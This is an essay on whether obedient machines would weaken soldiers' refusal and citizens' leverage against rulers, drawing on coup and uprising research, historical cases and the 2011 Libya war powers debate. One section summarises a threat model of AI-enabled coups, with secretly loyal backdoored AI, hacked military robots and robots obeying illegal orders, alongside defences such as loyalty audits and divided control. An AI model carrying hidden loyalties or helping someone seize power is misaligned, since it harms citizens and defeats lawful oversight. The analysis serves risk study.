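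A ruler can benefit even from partial automation. In Duck of Minerva's *autonomous weapons and incentives for oppression* (2016), Roff, a researcher on military ethics, argued that autonomous weapons would attract dictators as tools for use at home. A reader who replied to her described something much closer to existing technology, riot robots that people control from a distance. There would be fewer operators than riot police, and they would work in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists could watch them. Digital records would show what each operator did. The robots could also rely on non-lethal force, since no officer's life would be at risk, and so produce fewer martyrs. Operators would still be physically able to refuse orders, but each would have fewer colleagues to refuse with and would be easier to punish.

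Arendt raised a further objection to her own remark. She wrote that violence can always destroy power but can never create it, and that a state ruling by terror alone ends up paralysed. A ruler with robot soldiers could clear every public square and still be unable to make people teach, farm or repair the sewers with any care. Workers, rather than soldiers, would then be the ones who could refuse. This protection is weaker in a country that lives on oil revenue, and it would disappear if machines did the other work as well. Replying to the claim that people eventually rise against terror, Roff similarly argued that they may, but that a ruler with foreign aid or natural resources and good enough technology might still survive.

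The most sceptical treatment, the Effective Altruism Forum post *on ai weapons*, finds only weak reasons to expect autonomous weapons to make revolutions harder. Rebels could get AI of their own. Mechanised forces have tended to do badly against insurgents, partly because troops behind armour alienate the population, and robots may have the same effect. Replacing soldiers could even leave a ruler with fewer guards, because a gun crew can be sent to hold the palace gates against a crowd but an automatic gun that shoots down rockets can't. This last point applies to weapons bought for fighting other states, and a ruler who chooses weapons designed for crowd control will avoid the problem. The post acknowledges that soldiers helped to bring down governments in Sudan, Armenia and Bolivia in 2018 and 2019, and that an AI built for blind obedience would not have. It considers severe autocracy an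 unlikely but serious risk.

### A ruler's trouble with his guards

The need for obedience presents rulers with what economists call an agency problem, because they depend on subordinates who have their own aims and information. A colonel knows far better than the president whether his troops will fire on a crowd, and he may have reasons to keep it to himself. Employers ordinarily deal with such problems by checking the work and dismissing people who do it badly. Armed subordinates are a special case because they can also remove the ruler from power.

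Forces strong enough to protect a ruler are also strong enough to depose him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Dictators have good reason to worry about it. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups by regime insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32.

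Rulers protect themselves from their own armed forces in several ways. They create a presidential guard to watch the army and a second intelligence service to watch the guard. They also rotate commanders before they can form close ties, and promote relatives. Most of these measures make the army worse at fighting, since units that aren't allowed to talk to each other can't easily fight together. A ruler with enemies at home and abroad therefore has to accept more danger from one to reduce the danger from the other.

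Scholars disagree about how severe the trade-off is. In *The Guardianship Dilemma* (2015), Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev used a formal model to argue that the usual reasoning is flawed. Officers who overthrow a ruler inherit his enemies. If those enemies are strong, the officers gain less from a coup, so the army has a reason to stay loyal just when the ruler most needs to strengthen it. In their model, coups result mainly from disagreement about how serious the threat is.

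Obedient machines would offer a way out of the dilemma, because a drone has no family ties or political ambitions. Roff's essay in Duck of Minerva draws on a theory of political survival by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which every leader depends on a "winning coalition" of supporters to stay in office and has to keep rewarding them. Roff argued that a leader with automated forces could stop paying the people who do the repressing, and might control the rest of the coalition through fear instead of rewards.

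A ruler who replaces soldiers with machines still depends on the people who can command, update and switch off those machines. If a dictator buys drones from a foreign supplier, he may know these engineers less well than he knew his generals. The transition may also be dangerous for him. Horowitz, writing in 2018 about military innovation in general, observed that armed forces resist technology that threatens the standing of their elites, as the fighter pilots who dominate the US Air Force have been slow to welcome drones. American pilots can only lobby against such changes, but officers in a dictatorship who see that machines will soon make them unnecessary have a few years in which they could attempt a coup.

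Horowitz's earlier article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016), compared democracies, autocracies and the Islamic State, and warned that attention to rich democracies such as the United States might hide important trends elsewhere. In the 2018 article, he wrote that democracies want AI because it spares their soldiers and reduces the burden of war on the population, while autocracies, "which do not trust their people in the first place", want to depend on fewer people to fight. Both kinds of government have a motive, but only the autocratic one grows with distrust. This argument is about incentives and includes no count of what each kind of government buys. Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway, because an autocracy that buys armed drones may simply want to win a war.

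AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* suggests the opposite tendency. It argues that authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than democratic ones to hand important decisions to anyone or anything else, and cites China's Chairman Responsibility System, which reserves authority over nuclear weapons for the chairman. The two views are compatible, because a dictator can want machines to do the soldiers' work while keeping every decision for himself. In that case he would distrust machines that choose targets for themselves and favour ones that carry out his orders exactly, which would also remove the possibility of refusal.

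### What partial automation does to the odds

Suppose a president orders ten army units to carry out a crackdown, which works only if at least eight of them obey. Each unit has a 70% chance of obeying, whatever the others do. With these invented numbers, the chances that exactly eight, nine or ten units obey are 23.3%, 12.1% and 2.8%, so the crackdown succeeds about 38% of the time.

Now suppose the president replaces five units with machines that always obey and do the job as well as the soldiers did, while the other five units are as likely to obey as before. The order then succeeds if at least three of the five human units obey, which happens about 84% of the time.

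The gain depends heavily on how loyal the soldiers were in the first place:

| Chance that each unit obeys | Success with no machines | Success with five units automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 38% | 84% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 99.9% |

Using machines raises a president's chance of success by only about one percentage point if the army is reliable, which would hardly justify their cost. If units are as likely to refuse as to obey, it raises the chance from almost zero to 50 percent. These figures illustrate Horowitz's point about distrust.

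The weakest assumption is that units decide separately, because soldiers hear the same news, come from the same towns and telephone one another. In the extreme case, either all the human units obey, with probability 0.7, or none do. The order then succeeds 70% of the time, whether there are no machines or five, because it needs eight units and five machines can't carry it out alone. Automation makes no difference until eight units are machines, at which point success is certain.

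Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose the president is equally likely to give the order on a good day, when each unit obeys with probability 0.9, or on a bad day, when each obeys with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.7. The chance of success is then 49.2% without machines and 74.6% with five, a gain of about 25 percentage points, compared with about 45 when units decide independently. Correlated refusals therefore make partial automation less valuable to a ruler and full automation more tempting.

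Correlation between the units' decisions can help or hurt the protesters' chances. When an order needs eight units of ten, the president has a 70% chance of success if the units all obey or all refuse together, but only 38% if they decide separately. When it needs only five, his chance is still 70% if they act together, but rises to 95% if they decide separately. Machines can also fail together, since they may run the same software. If a fault or a hacker disabled all five machines one time in ten, the 84% in the first example would fall to 75%.

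The calculation treats units that refuse orders as absent, but in Hungary some of them handed over their weapons. It also assumes that the machines don't affect whether the remaining soldiers obey. Those soldiers might obey more readily because refusal looks pointless, or less readily because they expect to be replaced next.

### When soldiers had to choose

The best-known statistics come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), for which Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to bring down a government, end an occupation or secede. Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success if it reached its goal within a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Among the nonviolent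 campaigns, those that led soldiers or police to defect succeeded much more often, and large campaigns produced defections more often than small ones.

This fits the old theory, but it doesn't settle how much the defections caused. Soldiers are quick to leave a government they expect to fall, so a defection may be a sign that the government is already failing as well as a reason it fails. More recent figures also suggest that rulers can adapt without robots. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded. Individual cases are better evidence of cause, because they show who gave which order and what happened next.

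The Leipzig march of 9 October 1989 is evidence that the prospect of refusal restrains officials. About 70,000 people marched against the East German government, while some 8,000 police, soldiers and party militiamen stood ready. Many in the city expected a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty, but no unit mutinied that night. Three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur and two others in a public appeal for calm. The acting party chief in the district telephoned Berlin, got no clear instruction and let the march go ahead, a month before the Berlin Wall opened. However, the size of the crowd and Moscow's decision to keep Soviet troops in their barracks would have made officials hesitate anyway.

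In Beijing, a general's refusal did not stop the crackdown. In May 1989 the Chinese leadership ordered General Xu Qinxian to lead the 38th Group Army into the capital to enforce martial law. He refused. The army court-martialled him, and he spent about five years in prison. His troops went in under other officers, and historians hold them responsible for some of the worst shooting on the night of 3 June. The army killed at least several hundred people, and perhaps far more.

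Xu's direct refusal failed because no other commander accepted such severe consequences and the leadership had plenty of other units. It brought in troops from several regions, many of them far from the city, so that it could do without any one commander. This raised the number of units available without raising the number that had to obey. The crowds had been more successful when the first columns tried to enter the city on the night of 19 May. Residents blocked the roads and talked to the soldiers, and within days the troops pulled back. Residents might also have blocked an automated column, but there would have been no soldiers in it to talk to.

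In Tunisia, President Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali fled on 14 January 2011 after four weeks of protest. Historians doubt that he ever ordered the army to fire, though a famous account says its chief, Rachid Ammar, refused such an order. There was certainly disobedience in the police. On the day Ben Ali left, the head of an anti-terrorist unit seized members of the president's family at the airport without authority from above. The army was small and poorly funded compared with the police, and had little to lose from a change of government.

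In Egypt the police fought protesters for days and then collapsed on 28 January. The army took over the streets and announced on 31 January that it would not use force against the people. President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February, after at least 846 people had died, and the generals then governed the country.

In Syria thousands of soldiers deserted, but the units most important to President Bashar al-Assad stayed loyal. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 60 defectors in 2011, and many described orders to shoot at unarmed protesters. Assad had filled the officer corps and the elite divisions with members of his own religious minority, the Alawites, who feared what would happen to them if he fell. He used those divisions to fight and kept units whose loyalty he doubted away from the fighting. With Russian and Iranian help, he stayed in power for 13 years of war, until December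 2024, when his army largely stopped fighting and rebels reached Damascus in under two weeks.

Assad's methods resembled partial automation, in that he found the units that would always obey and made sure he needed few others. With machines, he wouldn't have had to find loyal units, share the spoils or depend on one community's fear. Machines might also have kept working in December 2024, when his soldiers left their posts. Across all five cases, soldiers were most willing to stand aside when they expected to keep their place under the next government. Conscience played some part, but it is hard to separate from self-interest because soldiers had good reason to claim it afterwards.

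### Soldiers who obeyed, or did worse than they were told

The historian Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) provides the strongest evidence against relying on people to refuse orders. It concerns a German reserve police battalion of about 500 middle-aged men, few of them committed Nazis. On 13 July 1942, outside the Polish village of Józefów, their commander ordered them to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. More men asked to stop once the shooting had begun, but far too few to prevent it, and the battalion shot some 1,500 people that day. Most of the men did not refuse, although Browning found no case in which a man was severely punished for refusing to kill.

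*on ai weapons* concludes that robots would have changed little in the worst mass killings because the perpetrators seldom objected. It adds that human killers also raped and tortured for reasons of their own, which a machine would not. The same reply appears in *Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong that opened with a warning that drones can't mutiny. One participant answered that a drone won't torture anybody out of boredom or cut off ears as trophies, and that an army can log its orders and keep them indefinitely. Another objected that soldiers do such things to people they regard as the enemy, and that it is harder to see one's own countrymen that way. Syria suggests that a ruler can get soldiers to see their countrymen as the enemy if the country is divided enough.

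American soldiers killed several hundred Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in March 1968, and the case supports arguments both for and against replacing soldiers with machines. Robots with proper limits would not have massacred the villagers. But a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, got the villagers out and reported what he had seen. The army still kept the massacre from the public for more than a year. To do what Thompson did, a machine would have had to recognise that its own side was committing a crime.

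Democracies, like dictatorships, can give machines cruel orders. A post on Duck of Minerva cites Alexander Downes's book *Targeting Civilians in War*, which found that democracies have historically been more likely than other states to target civilians, because they become desperate to win quickly. Machines that follow orders precisely would reduce the cruelty that soldiers add, but not the cruelty in the orders themselves, and the soldiers who might have objected to those orders, however few, would be gone.

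### Coups, with and without soldiers

The independence that lets soldiers refuse an illegal order also lets them remove a government that voters chose. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2010, and about half succeeded. Some removed elected leaders, such as Salvador Allende in Chile in 1973. Egypt's army, which was cheered in 2011 for declining to shoot protesters, overthrew the elected president Mohamed Morsi in July 2013. The following month, according to Human Rights Watch, security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters in one day at Rabaa Square in Cairo. If anyone could build machines that obeyed only lawful authority, an elected government with such an army might be safer using them.

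A coup also needs cooperation. Its leader has to persuade some soldiers to join and most of the others to stay in barracks, and in a settled democracy few officers would expect anyone to follow them. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, which researches the consequences of advanced AI, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove the need for this cooperation. Their report is the most detailed modern version of Arendt's worry. The AI they have in mind would outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers entirely.

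The report describes three ways such AI could help someone seize power. Leaders could openly make the AI in an institution loyal to themselves alone. Someone, most likely an executive at an AI developer, could build in a secret loyalty that the military's tests would miss. Or a few people with sole use of the most capable systems could use them to plan a takeover, hack military robots or build a private arsenal. A secret loyalty could spread, because one generation of AI might help to design the next and pass the loyalty on. A state that relied on such AI would face the guardianship dilemma again, this time with the supplier as the guard.

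Open loyalty to a head of state is the closest match to the older argument, and the report shows how it might come about without anyone setting out to abuse power. In one scenario, tension with a rival leads a country to buy robots in a hurry. The head of state, who is lawfully commander-in-chief, insists that they obey his orders. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances, the robots then carry out an illegal order. According to the report, better instructions will be hard to write, because a president has real authority and even judges may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis.

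A plotter would also need to automate only part of the army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The threshold is therefore lower than in the calculation above, where eight of ten units had to obey, and a fairly small automated force could matter even in a country whose human soldiers are all loyal to the constitution.

The report's scenarios are illustrations. They depend on AI far more capable than any that existed when the report appeared in April 2025, and most also assume that armies have deployed such AI widely. The report acknowledges that armed forces will be cautious and that outsiders will examine military AI closely, but argues that competition and crises can override caution. This is plausible, since American officials already cite rivalry as grounds for cutting safety reviews. Still, before any robot can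 obey an illegal order, procurement officers, engineers, generals and legislators have to accept its command structure. People can still refuse, but they have to do so several years earlier, when there may be nothing illegal to refuse. An officer who would never fire on parliament may sign a contract for robots that obey the commander-in-chief, because the contract is lawful and the army needs robots.

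For this reason, most of the report's remedies apply before deployment. It recommends that developers audit their systems for secret loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Dividing control in this way would protect a democracy from its president by the same method dictators have long used against their generals, which is to split the army into rival forces. It would probably also weaken the military in a similar way, because forces that run on different systems under separate command find it harder to fight together.

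## Citizens as soldiers, taxpayers and voters in wartime

Soldiers can protect other citizens by refusing orders, but citizens may also have some protection because the state needs them. A government that wants millions of recruits and a large tax income may have to offer something in return, and over decades such offers can become rights. A government may also hesitate to start a war if it has to ask voters to risk their lives. Machines could weaken citizens' bargaining power by reducing the number of people a state needs, and could weaken voters' caution about war by reducing the number it puts in danger.

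### Rights in return for soldiers and taxes

The best-known account of this bargaining is *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) by the American sociologist Charles Tilly. European rulers were at war much of the time and needed men, food and money. Their subjects hid grain, dodged recruiters and rioted against new taxes. Rulers could send troops to each village, but that was slow and used up part of what the troops collected, so they often negotiated. They summoned assemblies, let them approve taxes, and in later centuries paid pensions. Tilly thought much of modern citizenship came from these deals, which few rulers had wanted to make. He added that many states that became independent after 1945 got their weapons from a superpower, so their armies grew strong without any bargain with the population. Some of those armies took over the government.

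In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), Stanislav Andreski measured a state's need for people by its "military participation ratio", the share of the population it uses for war. The ratio is low in a kingdom that relies on a few thousand armoured knights, and the knights can take what they like from the peasants. If nearly every man fights, the rich have to treat the poor better. Andreski therefore expected a higher ratio to go with a narrower gap between classes. This prediction doesn't extend to democracy, since a society can be fairly equal without holding free elections.

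In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997), Margaret Levi argued that citizens' consent to military service is conditional, and that they are more willing to fight if they trust the government to keep its promises and think others are doing their share. French-speaking Canadians had reason to doubt both, and in 1917 they resisted conscription far more than English speakers did. Australia's government put conscription to the voters in 1916 and 1917 and lost both times. Conditional consent gives citizens bargaining power, because a government that cheats its soldiers will have trouble finding more.

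In *War and Endogenous Democracy* (2008), Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni used a formal model to explain why a ruling elite would give such people the vote when it could simply pay them. In their model, an elite can conscript a man but can't easily force him to fight hard. He will do so only if he expects to gain from victory.

An invented example, much simpler than the model itself, shows the reasoning. Suppose that hard fighting raises the chance of victory from 40% to 70%, and that soldiers count the danger and misery as a loss of 3 units. They will fight hard only if victory brings them at least 10, because 30% of 10 is 3. If victory is worth 100 to the elite, their effort is worth 30 to it. The elite would pay 70% of 10, or 7, on average, so it should offer the reward. But once the war is over, the elite has no reason to pay, and the soldiers know this. Giving them the vote solves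 the problem, since they can then vote themselves the reward.

Ticchi and Vindigni concluded that democracy is most likely when the foreign threat is moderate. If the threat is small, the elite doesn't need to offer soldiers anything. If it is very large, the elite will keep needing soldiers, so the soldiers can trust its promises without having the vote.

The same arithmetic can include machines, which they did not write about. Suppose the elite acquires weapons that win 90% of the time without the soldiers' effort and 95% of the time with it. The soldiers would now need a reward of 60 to fight hard, since 5% of 60 is 3. The elite would give up 57 on average to gain 5, so it would do better to fight without the soldiers and keep political power for itself.

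Technology changed states' demand for soldiers long before military robots existed. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage used data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. They found that armies grew very large in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and feed them, and shrank in the late twentieth, when states could deliver explosives accurately from far away. The French Revolution made little difference to the size of armies, although historians often credit it with inventing the mass army. If citizens gained rights because states needed soldiers, then railways contributed to their influence, which guided missiles began to weaken some decades ago.

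### Mass armies without votes, and votes without mass armies

The theory that states exchange votes for service closely fits what happened to men in Britain in the First World War, but it fits less well for women. Before the war, about two men in five could not vote. The government introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to practically all men over 21 and to servicemen from 19, while taking it away from conscientious objectors for five years. The same act gave women the vote only if they were over 30, and most of them also had to meet a property test. It therefore left out most of the young women who had made shells for the war.

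In 1917 Canada's government gave the vote to the wives, mothers and sisters of soldiers because it expected them to support conscription in the coming election, which it won with a majority.

Across many countries, the evidence linking mass armies to taxes on the rich is stronger than the evidence linking them to the vote. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage compared twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich heavily mainly when they mobilised whole populations for war. Supporters of these taxes argued that a state that conscripted poor men's sons should also conscript rich men's money. Extending the vote had little effect on top tax rates by itself. In *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), Adam Przeworski found that poorer men mostly won the vote when elites feared unrest, and that women won it later, when parties expected to gain from their support.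 War can cause unrest, so this explanation overlaps with one based on mass armies, but unrest can also lead elites to extend the vote in peacetime.

Many states have had mass armies and given their soldiers little in return. Prussia introduced general conscription in 1814, and for most of the period up to 1918 its parliamentary elections gave a small group of rich taxpayers as much weight as roughly the poorest four fifths of voters. The Soviet Union put more than 30 million people in uniform during the Second World War and went back to sending people to labour camps afterwards. North Korean men may serve for ten years. In Eritrea, national service officially lasts 18 months but can go on indefinitely, and the country has held no national election since independence in 1993. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but most in the southern states could not vote until 1965.

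Ticchi and Vindigni's model may explain why Stalin didn't have to give up power, since an elite in the model can keep it when the threat is extreme. But the model also predicts that the elite will redistribute income to its soldiers, and the Soviet government gave its veterans very little. A simpler explanation is that people can bargain only if they can withhold something. An Eritrean conscript who deserts risks prison, and many young Eritreans leave the country because they can't negotiate with its government. The need for soldiers seems to help people who already have some ability to organise.

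Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884 while it had a small volunteer army. India has never had conscription and has been a democracy since 1947, apart from 21 months of emergency rule in the 1970s. The United States ended the draft in 1973, France stopped calling up young men in 2001 and Germany suspended conscription in 2011, and none of them took the vote away from anyone. If people had rights only while the state needed them as soldiers, those rights should have eroded somewhat by now.

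This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the vote depends on military service from year to year. It is weaker evidence about a heavily automated state, since all these governments still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers. Courts and parties also defend rights once they exist, and voters would punish any attempt to remove them. Erosion would more likely appear in what governments do for the poor, where the record fits the theory somewhat better, since top tax rates fell a long way after the age of the mass army. Globalisation and changes in economic thinking could explain that fall equally well.

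### The rentier-state analogy

A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends little on taxing its citizens. Several writers use it as a model for a state that doesn't need its citizens as soldiers. Tilly argued that rulers had to bargain with their subjects to get taxes and soldiers. By the same reasoning, a ruler who doesn't need people's money has no reason to consult them about how to spend it, and he can buy their goodwill with subsidies or pay police to suppress them.

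Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that states that relied heavily on oil exports were less democratic. Low taxes and spending on internal security were part of the reason. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they had oil. It found that growing dependence on resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian, and that many oil states had already been autocracies. Ross later argued that the harm dates mainly from the 1970s, when governments took over the foreign companies that had kept much of the oil revenue.

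If Ross is right about timing, oil mostly helps existing autocrats stay in power. Norway found oil as an established democracy and remained one. By analogy, automated forces would do much more to preserve dictatorships than to overthrow democracies. The Gulf monarchies also suggest that a state's need for soldiers may not help people who lack other leverage. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates introduced conscription in 2014, and neither gave its recruits a say in government in return.

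The analogy breaks down because oil is in the ground whether or not citizens cooperate, and foreign firms can pump it, while a state with drones still depends on workers to build them and taxpayers to fund them. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) writes that if machines made the machines, the link between labour and victory would largely disappear. He regards paying workers and giving them the vote as two ways of gaining their consent, because elites have needed ordinary people's labour and have found consent cheaper than force. Automated forces would make coercion cheaper and loyalty less useful. This part of the argument is, as Gartzke says, "highly speculative", because it depends on automating the economy as well as the army. Kulveit and co-authors have since made a broader argument about states that no longer need their citizens.

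### Kant's voters and Chamayou's drones

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that if citizens have to consent to a war, they will hesitate to start one, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it out of their own pockets, repair the damage and carry the debt. A monarch who regards the country as his property gives up none of his banquets or hunts, and can decide on war as if it were a pleasure trip. Kant's argument doesn't assume that citizens are kinder or wiser than the monarch, only that they are the ones who suffer in a war.

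Historical data support him only in part. Democracies have hardly ever fought one another, but they fight other kinds of states about as often as autocracies do. A war would place much the same burden on a democracy's citizens whoever the enemy was, so fear of that burden can't explain the difference.

Grégoire Chamayou, a French philosopher, argued in a 2013 book that drones remove a condition Kant relied on, which is that waging war puts citizens' lives at risk. *The Drone Penal Colony* (Wills, 2018) sets out his argument. Thomas Hobbes had described an exchange in which subjects obey the sovereign and the sovereign protects them. For Kant, a republic reverses part of this exchange, because a sovereign who exposes citizens to death must first obey them. If the state can wage war without exposing any citizens, it no longer needs their consent. Chamayou concludes that once war is remote-controlled,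 citizens might "no longer even have a say in it". He calls the result "democratic militarism", in which voters accept wars because none of their own soldiers die.

States had ways to spare their citizens the risks of war before drones, and Chamayou does not claim otherwise. The British Empire fought many of its nineteenth-century wars with soldiers recruited in the colonies, so the British at home could enjoy the rights Kant thought citizens should have while other people bore the risk. A government that wants to spare its voters can hire foreigners, bomb from a great height or send machines.

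A reviewer in Society and Space thought that this weakened the case. The reviewer observed that all aerial bombing involves self-preservation at the enemy's expense, and asked when citizens have ever kept a government from using force for any length of time. American opposition to the Vietnam War helped end the draft and eventually the American part in the war, but only after years of fighting and some 58,000 American deaths. Voters' restraint has usually limited how long a costly war can last, but it has been much less reliable at stopping governments from starting one, which is the decision Kant was thinking about.

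Kant also listed costs of war other than the fighting. A war fought by machines still costs money, and taxpayers could object to that, but governments rarely make the choice so plain to them. The United States paid for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan largely by borrowing, and even cut taxes in the year it invaded Iraq. Kant counted debt among the evils of war, but a debt that falls due in thirty years does little to deter a voter today.

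But Chamayou (2015) also argues in *A Theory of the Drone* that an enemy who can't reach soldiers will look for easier targets, so a state that completely protects its forces tends to "divert reprisals toward its own population". If so, citizens would still be exposed to war, and might either restrain their government, as Kant expected, or demand revenge, as most Americans did after September 2001.

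### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

In 2011 the US government cited the low risk to its own forces as a legal argument for continuing a military operation without a vote in Congress. The dispute was over the War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed in 1973 over President Nixon's veto. Just Security, a legal journal, says the resolution was meant to keep any president from taking the country to war without Congress's authorisation or even its knowledge. A president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", and must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation or one of a few exceptions applies. The resolution doesn't define "hostilities".

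American forces began bombing Muammar Gaddafi's military in Libya in March 2011, under a UN mandate to protect civilians. In early April they handed command to NATO and moved to what the US government called a supporting role, which included refuelling and intelligence but also, from 23 April, strikes by armed drones. The operation continued after 20 May, when it reached the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, although Congress had not authorised it.

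Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, gave the government's reasons to a Senate committee. Harold Koh was the State Department's legal adviser, and he argued that four limits together kept the operation below the level of "hostilities":

- **Mission.** American forces were supporting a NATO operation with a narrow UN mandate.
- **Exposure.** There had been no American casualties, no threat of significant ones, and no active exchanges of fire.
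- **Escalation.** With no ground troops involved, the conflict was unlikely to grow.
- **Means.** The United States was using only modest force compared with a full air campaign.

Koh relied on a 1975 letter from government lawyers to Congress, which described hostilities as a situation in which American units are "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with enemy units. The word "exchanges" mattered because there is no exchange if only one side can shoot. He added that Congress had deliberately left "hostilities" vague, and that earlier presidents had not applied the 60-day rule even in Lebanon, Grenada and Somalia, where there was serious fighting. Several leaders in Congress, including the Republican speaker of the House, agreed that the Libya operation was legal. John Kerry, who chaired the committee, said, "No American is being shot at."

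At the same hearing, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher replied in *Libya and War Powers* (2011) that Congress had passed the War Powers Resolution partly because Nixon had bombed Cambodia. He noted that this campaign also involved no American ground troops or substantial casualties, and that everyone had understood it to be hostilities. On the government's reading, he argued, a sufficiently powerful country could "pulverize" another, perhaps with nuclear weapons, without engaging in hostilities, so long as its own losses were small. He also thought Americans would obviously call it war if another country bombed them without losing anyone.

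Fisher had two pieces of evidence from inside the government. First, the Pentagon was paying an extra $225 a month in "imminent danger pay" to service members who flew over Libya or served on ships within 110 nautical miles of it. Koh adequately answered that troops in Greece and dozens of other peaceful places got similar pay. The second piece of evidence was harder to answer. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which normally settles such questions for the executive branch, had approved the start of the operation but did not support the claim that it did not amount to hostilities. President Obama relied on Koh and the White House counsel instead.

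FAS, a science-policy group, observed that the government accepted that its forces were in an "armed conflict" in Libya but denied that they were in "hostilities". Chesney (2011), in *Koh's Written Testimony on the WPR*, thought that Koh was struggling on this point. Koh's own footnotes weakened his position by citing a House report according to which the resolution's drafters had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because they considered "hostilities" somewhat broader. Koh (2011) responded in *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, that lawyers had not generally used the international law of war to interpret the resolution. That explains why the two terms could differ, but not why an armed conflict would fall outside the term that the drafters considered broader.

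Koh's argument also conflicted with past practice. According to Just Security, presidents of both parties had routinely reported air strikes as hostilities even when American forces were not in danger.

The argument prevailed anyway, because neither Congress nor the courts stopped the operation. JURIST's *US Involvement and the War Powers Resolution* records that the House of Representatives rejected a resolution to approve the operation (123 to 295) and then another to cut off its funding (180 to 238). The full Senate never voted on an authorisation. A federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by ten members of the House because they had no standing to sue. NATO ended its campaign in October, after rebels had killed Gaddafi.

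The war in Libya partly supports Chamayou's argument, because the American government said openly that it needed less permission from Congress when Americans were unlikely to die. But Congress could have cut off funding, and more than half of the members who voted declined to. The United States also flew most of its missions with crewed aircraft rather than drones, and the pilots were safe because Libya's air defences were weak and soon destroyed.

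Danger to soldiers has not reliably made presidents ask Congress for authority, either. Fisher mentions that President Truman went to war in Korea in 1950 without seeking it, and called the war a "police action". More than 30,000 Americans died in battle there. The war did hurt Truman politically. It became known as "Truman's War", and he left office deeply unpopular. In Libya no Americans died, so voters had little to punish.

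Koh had presented the four limits as a combination peculiar to Libya. In 2025 the Trump administration used part of it to justify a series of strikes on boats that it suspected of carrying drugs. Euronews (2025) reported in early November, as the 60 days ran out, that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel did not consider the strikes to be hostilities of the kind the law covered. Washington Examiner's *Trump administration argues Caribbean strikes do not meet requirements to be regulated* quotes an official explaining that drones carried out most of the strikes, flying from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any Americans. POGO, a watchdog group, called Libya the most direct precedent. Unlike the Libya operation, however, the strikes had no UN mandate or NATO command, and the United States was not playing a supporting role. The administration relied mainly on the part of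 Koh's argument about the safety of American forces, and the Office of Legal Counsel, which had withheld its support in 2011, now made that argument itself.

A future government could apply this reasoning to any weapon that keeps its own people far enough away. Congress could prevent that by defining "hostilities" to include attacks that put no American at risk. It could start from Durbin's 2011 remark, quoted by Fisher, that "hostilities by remote control are still hostilities."

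### How voters respond to casualties, drafts and machines

Surveys allow a more direct test of whether voters care about their own side's losses. In *War, Presidents, and Public Opinion* (1973), John Mueller found that support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. The first hundred deaths therefore mattered much more than a hundred deaths later on. In *Success Matters* (2006), Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler argued that Americans will accept considerable losses if they expect to win. On this view, casualties restrain a government most when the war is going badly.

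In *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky ran an experiment to test how conscription affects public support for war. They gave Americans descriptions of a possible war in which the army would either draft people or rely on volunteers. Support was lower with a draft in several versions of the experiment, and self-interest seemed to explain the difference, as Kant would have expected. Such an experiment can isolate the effect of the draft, but the participants knew they were not about to be called up.

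The Vietnam draft lottery is an even better test because it put real men at risk by chance. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared men whose birthdays gave them low lottery numbers, and so a high risk of being drafted, with men whose numbers kept them safe. Those with low numbers became more opposed to the war and more likely to vote Democratic.

Governments don't necessarily behave as these results suggest. Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James reported in *No Professional Soldiers, No Militarized Interstate Disputes?* (2003) that states with conscript armies got into more military disputes than states with volunteer armies. This may be mostly because countries with dangerous neighbours are more likely to have conscription. A draft also gives a government more soldiers to use. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a state will be peaceful because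 its public is reluctant to go to war.

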